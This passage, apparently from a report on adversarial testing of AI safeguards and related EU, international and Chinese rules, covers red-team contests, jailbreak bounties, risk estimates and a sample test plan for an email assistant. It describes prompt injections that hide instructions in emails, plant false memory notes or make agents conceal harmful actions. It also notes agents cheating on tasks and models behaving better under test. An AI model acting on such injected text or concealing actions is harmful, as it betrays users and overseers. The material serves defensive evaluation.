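5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and write down why.

The first step turns a rule for users into a requirement for the developer. The maker of the homework helper might change "pupils may not ask for full solutions" to "a pupil who tries for half an hour must not get a full solution". A test can show that the helper violates the second statement, but not that it violates the first. For the last step, the institute recommends showing the written reasons to outside reviewers and publishing them, with sensitive parts removed if necessary.

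The institute fixes the order of the steps and supplies a template of questions, so that different developers' answers are easier to compare. The developer chooses the attacks, the attackers' budget and the requirement, and can set a requirement that is easy to meet. A developer who can't justify the fifth step shouldn't release the system, but there is no pass mark, and the developer decides whether its own justification is adequate.

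Developers also decide whether a model's safeguards need this much testing. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, describes a two-stage process. Staff first assess whether the model has dangerous abilities, then whether the measures against misuse work. Outside testers can help with either stage, but the report recommends them only "where appropriate".

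### From red-team hours to an estimate of harm

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written with the UK institute, presents one for an imaginary company whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and works on the attack for more than two weeks.

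Experts first write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need answered. Each red team member then tries to get answers to them, in any order. Graders score every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the same model gives without safeguards). This produces a curve for each tester showing how many requests they got answered over time.

Constant account bans would interrupt this work, so the company doesn't enforce them during the main test. Instead, it tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty. A separate team works out how long the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts past the company's identity checks.

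The company then estimates how many attackers would put up with the delay. The risk per year is

risk = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the average damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards change only the time an attack takes:

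*p*_with(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_without(*r*/*Q*)

Here *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is how many the attacker makes per day without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) is the extra time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards.

Suppose 100 novices a year attempt an attack, and each has a 5% chance of success once an assistant has answered 200 requests. Without safeguards, a novice who makes ten requests a day gets those answers in 20 days. If 50 of the novices would work that long, an average of 2.5 attacks a year succeed. Now suppose the red team needed 40 extra days to get the 200 answers. If only ten novices would keep going for 60 days, the average falls to 0.5. If 0.3 attacks a year would have succeeded without an assistant, the protected assistant adds 0.2 successful attacks a year.

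The company multiplies this increase by the damage per attack to estimate the risk. It doesn't release the assistant if the estimate is above a threshold set beforehand. This rule is much clearer than the one in the institute's five steps, although the company still chooses the threshold.

The estimate rests on six assumptions about attackers:

- They never succeed in less than two weeks.
- They make the same number of attempts every year, spread evenly over time.
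- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The assistant affects the risk only by changing how long an attack takes.
- Attackers make the same requests in the same order, with or without safeguards.
- They want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can compensate with cautious estimates. The assumption of independence is particularly doubtful, because one person can post a jailbreak that everyone else then uses. In the example, if a published jailbreak cut the 40 extra days to five, and 45 novices would work for 25 days, the assistant would add almost two successful attacks a year instead of 0.2. An attacker could also take refused requests to a less protected model.

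The estimate also depends on the red team, whose members have to be at least as skilled, informed and well equipped as the novices they stand in for. The company should pay them well for successful attacks and avoid giving them a reason to hold back, such as shares in the company. The company also has to assume that the model doesn't behave better because it detects a test.

After release, the red team keeps looking for jailbreaks, including on black markets. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the company has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. The researchers simulated all the safeguards failing at once. In that simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because attackers still needed time to do their work, so a response within one month would have been fast enough.

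Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They also say the argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm. The argument therefore does not cover many attacks on agents, since a single prompt injection can make an assistant forward a confidential file.

### Public competitions

A competition can attract far more attackers than a developer could hire. Between 8 March and 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK institute ran a competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models, several of them not yet released. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 of them successful, and $171,800 in prizes.

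The organisers set 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools, a forbidden outcome and written success criteria. In one, contestants tried to make an assistant disclose another patient's medical records. Contestants chose their own attacks and didn't know which model they were attacking. Programs judged the results first, and experts from the UK and US institutes decided appeals.

Every model failed repeatedly in every kind of scenario. Instructions hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% of sessions for messages typed directly to it.

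The organisers then chose 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, models failed in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, most models failed in nearly all of them. The attacks also worked on two models that hadn't been in the contest. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models tended to work widely on weaker ones. A fixed set of attacks can therefore be a demanding test if skilled people have recently developed it against strong models.

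A later contest had stricter success criteria. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models, scenarios, criteria and way of counting had all changed since the earlier contest, so the drop from its 27.1% rate doesn't show that agents had improved.

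Contestants saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. This is reasonable in one respect, since real attackers seldom know so much, but a more skilled or patient attacker with the same knowledge might do better.

Prize rules influence what contestants look for. The 2025 agent contest rewarded speed, the number of successes and being first. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, the shortest successful attack on each challenge earned $200. Contestants there outperformed the automated search under a stricter rule. Their attacks counted only if the assistant also finished the user's own task, while the search had to complete only the attacker's.

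These contests set no failure rate that would block a release. Sponsors receive the attacks on their own models and decide how to respond. Dziemian and colleagues gave the full data to the UK and US institutes, so the developers weren't the only ones who could examine it.

### Bug bounties and the severity of a jailbreak

A bug bounty, unlike a competition, can stay open as long as a system is in use. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests using one to keep the risk estimate up to date after release. The tester chooses the method, and the developer decides which findings qualify and how much to pay for them.

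A count of reported jailbreaks isn't a good measure of danger, because one may reveal a trivial fact and another may help with a serious attack on a power grid. In mid-2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks that involve computer attacks, along with a programme for reporting them in Claude Fable 5. Reviewers score each jailbreak on four points:

- how much it gives an attacker beyond the tools already available
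- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would score high, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

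*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed an industry scale in November 2026 for grading jailbreaks by what they enable, how broadly they work and how easy they are to use. The scale resembles CVSS, the standard way of scoring software flaws. A shared scale could support a release rule such as "no known jailbreak at level 3 or above", but developers would still have to adopt it. In its report on Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the highest level on its scale.

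Bounties work only if developers act on the reports. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks. He says that even FAR.AI, which he leads and which tests models for many developers, gets an uneven response. Developers listen, but they dispute how serious a finding is, set their own deadlines and don't promise to fix it.

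A bounty that nobody wins is also weak evidence of safety, because attackers can spend far more time on a model after its launch. The security site HEAL Security reported that outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works for almost any harmful request. Within days of the launch, a well-known red-teamer announced that he had got past the safeguards, though his announcement doesn't establish that the method was universal. If 10,000 people each spent an hour attacking a new model on its first day, they would spend about ten times as many hours as the bounty's participants did.

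### Gray Swan's new Arena and its tracker

In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena, its competition site, with a $300,000 prompt injection contest. Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until 2 November. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, contestants attacked agents running in the same software that customers use. Reflection AI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind paid for the prizes.

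Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the weakest models in the first Arena contest, in September 2024, failed within minutes, and that skilled contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected ones within about a day. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that models have since become much more robust, and that attacks on agents take more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to attempt them. Lower success rates in such contests may therefore partly reflect a shortage of capable attackers.

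The Arena's November contest shows how unevenly that skill is distributed. It ran from 16 to 27 November, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 4,508 participants, 5.7 million messages and 157,308 successes. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, had any success. A developer who hired three participants at random would have had a 40% chance of getting none who succeeded. The success rate per message ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

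The tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, collects results from 17 benchmarks that Gray Swan runs on new models. Two of the benchmarks measure how well safeguards withstand jailbreaks from people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. The table gives the chance that one attempt succeeds.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
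| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gray Swan uses a fixed set of test items and keeps it private so that it doesn't end up in training data. Readers can use the one-attempt measure to compare models, but it is a poor guide to how well a model resists a persistent attacker (see the previous section).

The tracker sets no score that a model must reach before release, and some of its benchmarks don't involve an attacker. Of these, the one that drew the most attention at the launch measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It runs variants of 25 scenarios five times each (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). A low cheating rate on this benchmark isn't evidence of adversarial robustness.

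Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in the results. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises red teaming, evaluations and safety training, which the company sells to the kind of developers it ranks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have used its help to test models before release. On 2 December, the tracker added prompt-injection results for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so it now also ranks a system that carries the company's name. These ties are a good reason for someone else to repeat the tests, though they don't show that the scores are biased, and Gray Swan publishes an independence policy.

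### Other independent protocols

FAR.AI measures robustness by how much it costs to find a successful attack. Its program, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, combined components of known jailbreaks into a vast range of attacks. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one subject area. Finding an attack that worked across all areas cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

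FAR.AI used the same toolkit and conditions for each model and let the program search for that model's weaknesses. The prices are for an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

FAR.AI also published a minimum standard, which lists attacks that every leading model should withstand because other developers already use defences against them. FAR.AI can't block the release of a model that fails the standard, but it suggests that governments could require the systems they buy to meet it.

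OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) sets out a general procedure for companies that build their own products on a model. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, released it on 20 October. The manual divides the work into eight phases, shown here with examples from an email assistant.

| Phase | Example |
|---|---|
| Planning | Agree which mailboxes testers may attack |
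| Reconnaissance | Find out which model and tools the assistant uses |
| Attack surface mapping | List every place where a stranger's text can enter |
| Exploitation | Try to make the assistant forward a message |
| Persistence | Check whether one message can affect later sessions |
| Impact assessment | Work out what a real attacker could have taken |
| Reporting | Record the attack so that others can repeat it |
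| Remediation | Repair the weakness |

Testers can easily overlook the persistence phase if they reset the system before every attack. If an assistant stores notes about its user, a malicious email could plant a false note that changes its behaviour weeks later. The phases describe the work and its order, and a company can combine them with whatever release threshold suits the product.

Free software lets outsiders do some testing without a contract. Franco (2026), who heads a security laboratory in Italy, used the open-source toolkit HackAgent to test three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. The toolkit uses one language model to attack another, scores the replies and logs every attempt.

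### What developers report

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked that jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer worked, then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's collection of jailbreaks for computer attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% is not the deployed system's failure rate or a worst-case figure.

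Anthropic's tests of prompt injection give the attacker repeated attempts. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, quotes figures from the report on Fable 5 for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. The success rate was 0.41%, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The meaning of this rate depends on whether it is a share of attempts or of scenarios. If 0.41% of attempts succeed, an attacker averages 0.8 successes per scenario, but if attackers succeed in 0.41% of scenarios, almost every scenario withstood all 200 attempts.

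Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, despite finding that it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two forms of safety case meant to justify releasing a model. The company can argue that the model isn't capable of causing the harm in question. If the model is capable of it, the company has to argue that its safeguards keep the risk tolerably low and support this with evidence from attacks on the safeguards.

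Developers sometimes pause work for safety reasons. While preparing Astra, OpenAI paused those internal activities with the model that did not yet meet its strengthened security controls, and increased its testing of safeguards. But the pause depended on whether the controls were in place, not on an attack success rate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to decide. Without a threshold set in advance, a developer can call almost any result acceptable.

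### A test plan for an email assistant

Suppose a company wants to release an assistant that reads a customer's mailbox, summarises new messages, and sends, forwards or deletes messages on request. The numbers in this example are invented.

The attacker in this threat model is a stranger who can email the customer. They have their own account to practise on, know how the defences work and can spend two weeks on the attack. They can write anything in a message, including text that the customer won't see, but can't read the customer's mailbox or change the company's software. Customers who try to jailbreak the assistant are a different threat and need a separate test.

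A program checks the log of the assistant's actions and records a successful attack if the assistant sends, forwards or deletes anything the customer didn't ask it to. This check misses attacks that do harm in other ways. In a scenario from Dziemian and colleagues, a marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. To catch such attacks, a language model uses written criteria to compare each summary with the mailbox, and a person checks a sample of its decisions. The company counts an attack as successful even if the assistant mentions what it did, because a customer can't take back a message that has reached a stranger.

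The testers build 90 imitation mailboxes, each with a different task and a made-up owner. They hide 30 from the staff who will repair the defences.

Static screening comes first because it takes little effort. The testers try ten known injections in each of the other 60 mailboxes. At least one works in 24 of them with the defences off, and in two with the defences on. The test with the defences off shows whether the attacks are strong enough to test the defences at all. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed models. An assistant built on one of those closed models would probably pass all 95, with or without defences. A bad result at this stage is enough to delay the release, but after a good one the company still has further tests to run.

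In the adaptive search, a program with a full description of the defences writes up to 500 attacks per mailbox and revises them based on the assistant's responses. It succeeds in nine mailboxes, including the two that failed the static screening. Eight experienced human testers then spend two weeks each on the assistant, with a bonus for every new kind of attack, and succeed in five more mailboxes. At least 14 of the 60 mailboxes are vulnerable, seven times as many as the screening found.

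In eight of the 14 attacks, the assistant sent, forwarded or deleted a message. The company changes the software around the model so that the customer must first confirm any such action on a screen showing the recipient and the full text. This protection works even when the model doesn't recognise an attack, but it depends on customers reading the screen, so the company should also test whether they notice a wrong address after confirming 20 harmless messages. The other six attacks produced misleading summaries, and the company retrains the model to resist attacks of this kind.

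The testers first repeat the successful attacks to check the repairs. Attackers will adapt to the new version, so the testers then run a new search and a new round of human attacks on the 30 hidden mailboxes. They also give the assistant 300 ordinary requests, to make sure it hasn't started refusing to summarise harmless newsletters. The company wrote its release rule before the first test:

| Result of the retest | Decision |
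|---|---|
| Any message sent, forwarded or deleted without the customer's confirmation | No release |
| Misleading summaries in more than two of the 30 mailboxes | No release |
| More than nine of the 300 ordinary requests fail because of the defences | No release |
| None of these | Release to a small group, then to more customers in stages |

If the retest finds no unconfirmed actions, two mailboxes with misleading summaries and four failed requests, the company can begin the release, but its evidence is limited. Even with no unconfirmed actions in 30 mailboxes, the true rate against similar attackers could still be about 10%. That would be far too high if the model were the only safeguard against sending private messages to strangers, so the confirmation screen is essential. The true rate of misleading summaries could be almost 20%. A company whose customers rely on the summaries for legal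 deadlines should set a stricter limit and test more mailboxes.

If the assistant fails the retest, the company needs new hidden mailboxes for the next one, because its staff will study the failures to fix them.

The plan also states when to test again:

- The company changes the model, its standing instructions or its filters.
- The assistant gets a new tool, such as access to the customer's calendar.
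- Somebody publishes a new kind of attack, or a customer reports one.
- Three months have passed since the last full test.

After a small change to a filter, testers can repeat the old attacks and run a short adaptive search. When an assistant gains a new tool, they also need a new threat model. For example, once the assistant can read a user's calendar, a stranger can reach it through a meeting invitation without sending an ordinary email.

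## What laws and formal standards require

Most developers, like the company with the email assistant, write their own release rules, but a law or formal standard could set them instead. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, was the first comprehensive law on AI. Two of its articles require providers, the companies that put AI on the market, to deal with adversarial inputs, but neither article sets a minimum score.

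### Two duties in the EU AI Act

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. High-risk systems include those that employers use to choose staff or that police use in law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts. The official text is on the European Commission's *Article 15* page.

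The article deals with accidents and attacks separately. Paragraph 4 concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when a system interacts with people or other systems. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires a system to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit its weaknesses to alter its use, outputs or performance. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) likewise distinguishes adversarial from non-adversarial causes of unwanted outputs. A provider who tests a system only on blurred pictures or accidental spelling mistakes therefore has evidence for paragraph 4 but hardly any for paragraph 5.

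The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits some attackers better than others. A job applicant who hides instructions in a CV to make a hiring system rank her first is clearly a third party. An employer who has bought the system and manipulates it into rejecting older applicants is an authorised user, so it is less clear that paragraph 5 covers him. Article 9 partly fills this gap by requiring providers to consider foreseeable misuse.

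Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention adversarial testing, although a provider could hardly show that its system is resilient without it. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the level of robustness and cybersecurity for which the provider tested the system. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, the provider checks its own compliance before release. It can therefore choose the attacks, run them, and decide whether the system's robustness is appropriate.

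Article 55 is more explicit about adversarial testing. It requires providers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* to conduct and document such testing as part of evaluating their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". These models can do many kinds of task and are powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

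A protocol can be standardised without fixing the inputs, for example by setting the search method or the attacker's budget. "State of the art" means that an acceptable protocol has to change as attacks improve. A provider who tested a model in 2026 with only the suffixes from 2023 would struggle to meet that description.

### When the duties apply

In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. One stated reason was that the standards meant to help providers comply were late. The date for Article 55 didn't change.

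| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Adversarial testing of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that produce certain sexual images | 2 December 2026 |
| Article 15 for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15 for safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026. Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A company that breaks the rules for general-purpose models risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

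High-risk systems already in use face looser rules. A hiring system released in November 2027 has to meet Article 15 only if its design changes significantly after the duty begins. If a public authority uses the system, the provider and the authority must comply by August 2030 regardless. Attackers can keep developing new methods against an old system, so the exemption may cover some of the systems that most need a new test.

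### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a provider can meet Article 55. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available.

The Code's safety and security chapter requires safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and attacks that retrain the model. Evaluators must try to bring out everything the model can do, using skills and resources that match those of the people likely to misuse it. They must also check how far someone could get around the safeguards. A provider relying on a static test would find it hard to meet these requirements.

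Signatories must also give their evaluation teams enough time, computing power and access to the model. Besides using their own staff, they must bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. This goes further than the Frontier Model Forum's advice to use outside testers "where appropriate".

The Code is less specific about what counts as a pass. Each provider defines its own levels of risk, decides which are acceptable, and explains its reasoning in a report to the EU's AI Office. The AI Office can challenge that reasoning, but two providers could still set different limits for the same danger.

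The provider also has to name the people responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The provider must give the people in these roles adequate staff, money, information and computing power. If the person who owns a risk also runs the red team, for example, a separate assurance team can ask whether the attacks were too weak.

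### A ban that depends on how users get around safeguards

On 2 December 2026, the EU began to prohibit AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers other systems if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards against it.

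According to the explanatory notes in the European Union's amending regulation, "adequate" safeguards should match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of such output. Providers have to allow for foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards "without significant technical modification".

A provider can't demonstrate this by testing only plain requests, since users will reword the ones that fail. The rule therefore comes close to requiring an adaptive test, although it doesn't use the term. It also allows for some attacks succeeding, because a provider may "sufficiently reduce" the risk without eliminating it, but it doesn't define what attack success rate is low enough.

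Someone who downloads a model and retrains it to remove its refusals has probably made a significant technical modification. A provider that learns of a way to do this must still take reasonable corrective measures, and what is reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the model.

A successful attack during testing for this ban may produce material that is illegal to make or possess. The regulation mentions red teaming as a legitimate use in connection with child sexual abuse material, but only where national law provides a defence. Testers therefore need legal advice in each country where they plan to work before they start.

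### European standards in December 2026

The Act leaves the technical detail to *harmonised standards*. The European Commission requests these from European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, and reviews the results. Its *General FAQ* explains that if a standard accurately reflects the law, the Commission can publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Providers don't have to follow the standard, but if they do, authorities presume they meet the requirements it covers.

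| Standard | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In force as a harmonised standard |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity, including adversarial testing | Draft, with publication planned for January 2027 |
| EN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project begun in August 2026 |

EN 18286 was the first standard published in support of the EU AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It covers how a company organises and documents its work. Following EN 18286 isn't evidence of adversarial robustness, because a company could do so and still sell a system that fails under attack.

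The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, matters most for adversarial testing. It includes clauses on choosing relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, stating what the attacker knows, red teaming, criteria for accepting the result, and the events in a system's life that should trigger a test. The plan for the email assistant involves much the same decisions.

The draft says it provides "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure works, but it covers adversarial testing in about one page and acceptance criteria in less than one. That is too little space to set separate pass marks for a hiring system, a border camera and a medical scanner. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use another and justify the choice in its documentation. The draft also states that it does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

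The draft's definitions reflect the field's history. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which fits an altered photograph but not a jailbreak written from scratch. The draft therefore defines direct and indirect prompt injection separately and has a short clause on generative AI.

The standard on robustness itself, EN 18229-5, is further behind. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for work on it. An earlier plan was to cover accuracy and robustness together in Part 2 of the series, under a project that DIN lists as starting in September 2025. Part 2 now covers transparency.

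The standards bodies have shortened their procedure to save time. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes rules that let a draft skip the final formal vote if it gets a positive response in consultation. The committee then deals with any comments in the next version. A standard could therefore come into use before the committee has answered experts' objections to its tests.

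Outsiders also have trouble following this work. Copyright restricts access to the standards, and most people have to buy them, so researchers who know how to break a proposed test may be unable to read it and point out its flaws. In November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure that the bodies writing AI standards are more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

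### Robustness of what, and to what?

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that the Act gives providers too little idea of what they have to show. Article 15 contains no metrics or thresholds and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of suitable benchmarks. They trace the problem to the Act's *horizontal* approach, which applies the same rules to every kind of AI in every sector.

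Under one proposal, a provider would first specify the "robustness of what", meaning which part of the system's performance has to stay stable. A video filter for children should almost never let a harmful film through, even if it blocks some harmless ones. A shop that wants to catch most thieves may accept more false alarms from its cameras. In a single figure for accuracy under attack, blocking a cartoon would count as much as letting a violent film through.

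The provider then specifies which changes in input the system has to withstand. Attacks are a serious concern for a self-driving car but may not be for an epidemiologist's forecast of a virus's spread. The relevant changes also depend on the data and the type of model. For example, pictures can be affected by noise and blur, and text by typing errors and substituted words.

Tamponi and colleagues illustrate this with two published studies of networks that detect disease in medical images. In the first, researchers ran six adversarial attacks, including AutoAttack, at three strengths each on a network that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides. In the second, researchers trained a network to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital, then tested it on American X-rays without any attack. Both teams measured how much worse the network became at telling diseased patients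 from healthy ones.

The comparison shows how differently two teams can test similar systems, but it doesn't establish that each chose the right test. Hospitals also differ in how they prepare tissue slides, and someone committing insurance fraud could alter an X-ray as well as a slide, so the difference in tests may simply reflect what the researchers wanted to study. Article 15's vagueness is therefore more worrying, because a provider could pick whichever kind of test its system passes.

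As a remedy, Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards that would set terminology and shared principles. Standards for particular fields, such as medicine, would list the changes in input that matter there and match them to suitable tests. The standards bodies would also keep a public collection of recommended methods and benchmarks, to which providers could add their experience between official revisions. Regulatory sandboxes, in which authorities supervise tests under realistic conditions, would complement the benchmarks. Like other published tests, though, the benchmarks would lose value once developers trained their systems against them.

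The case for general rules is partly practical, because fewer standards are easier to write and keep up to date. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, has recommended a small number of general rules, with rules for specific sectors only where strictly necessary. Even the general standards missed their April 2025 deadline. When Tamponi and colleagues wrote, the European committee had published 15 AI standards and had 25 projects under way. By July 2026 it had published 18 and was developing 35, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government. Separate standards for every sector would add to this backlog.

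General rules also cover products that nobody foresaw, and they let a company that sells one model to banks and hospitals avoid testing it under two unrelated procedures. The Joint Research Centre also wants the rules to be clear and prescriptive enough for specific uses, but Tamponi and colleagues consider this hardly feasible.

The two positions are easier to reconcile on how to test than on what failure rate to accept. Providers in every sector should state the attacker's budget, adapt the attack to the system and check the judge's accuracy, but the acceptable failure rate depends on who could be harmed. The Commission's request to the standards bodies permits this division, since it allows specifications for particular uses and asks for at least a range of technical options.

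### What international standards fix

Formal standards that mention robustness don't all standardise the same thing. Some explain the available methods, while others specify tests.

| Document | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Terms and an overview of methods for neural networks | The method, the attacks and the pass mark |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | How to choose and apply mathematical proofs | Which properties to prove for a given product |
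| IEEE 3129-2023 | Test specifications and indicators for image recognition | How robust a particular product needs to be |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Testing of AI, with a part on red teaming planned | Still under development in July 2026 |

ISO and IEC are the main international standards bodies for technology. The first part of their 24029 series divides methods for assessing robustness into three groups. Statistical methods measure how much worse a model performs on altered inputs than on unaltered ones. Formal methods prove that a property holds under restrictive assumptions. Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement.

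Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of ordinary pictures and 92% of foggy ones. If the provider tolerates a drop of five percentage points, the classifier passes this statistical test. But a buyer who knows only that the test was statistical can't tell whether anyone searched for the most damaging pictures.

The second part, whose scope appears in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, covers formal methods, including the certified robustness described earlier. Tamponi and colleagues expected a planned third part to cover adversarial robustness and changes in the data, but doubted that one document could give enough detail for every use.

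The engineering association IEEE has a narrower standard, 3129-2023, which specifies tests of image recognition services under both ordinary interference and adversarial attacks. Restricting the standard to one task makes it easier to define an error, but it does not cover chatbots or agents that read a picture and then act on it.

### NIST's taxonomy and China's quotas

In the United States, NIST has concentrated on defining terms. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies an attack by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities, access, and knowledge. Two testers who use these categories can tell whether their results concern the same threat. The taxonomy is voluntary, and it does not recommend an acceptable level of risk because that depends too heavily on the application.

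NIST has also drafted guidance, AI 800-1, on preventing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. The second public draft, from January 2025, advises developers to estimate how much a model could help someone cause serious harm and to manage that risk before release. It recommends red teaming as one source of evidence. This guidance is voluntary as well.

China has gone furthest in setting numerical requirements for testing. TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, set security requirements for companies that offer generative AI to the public. It required a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Assessors had to draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of another set that it shouldn't.

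The second limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. But the test is static, so passing it doesn't show how well a model would resist an attacker who adapts. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in November 2025.

### Lessons from fake faces and fingerprints

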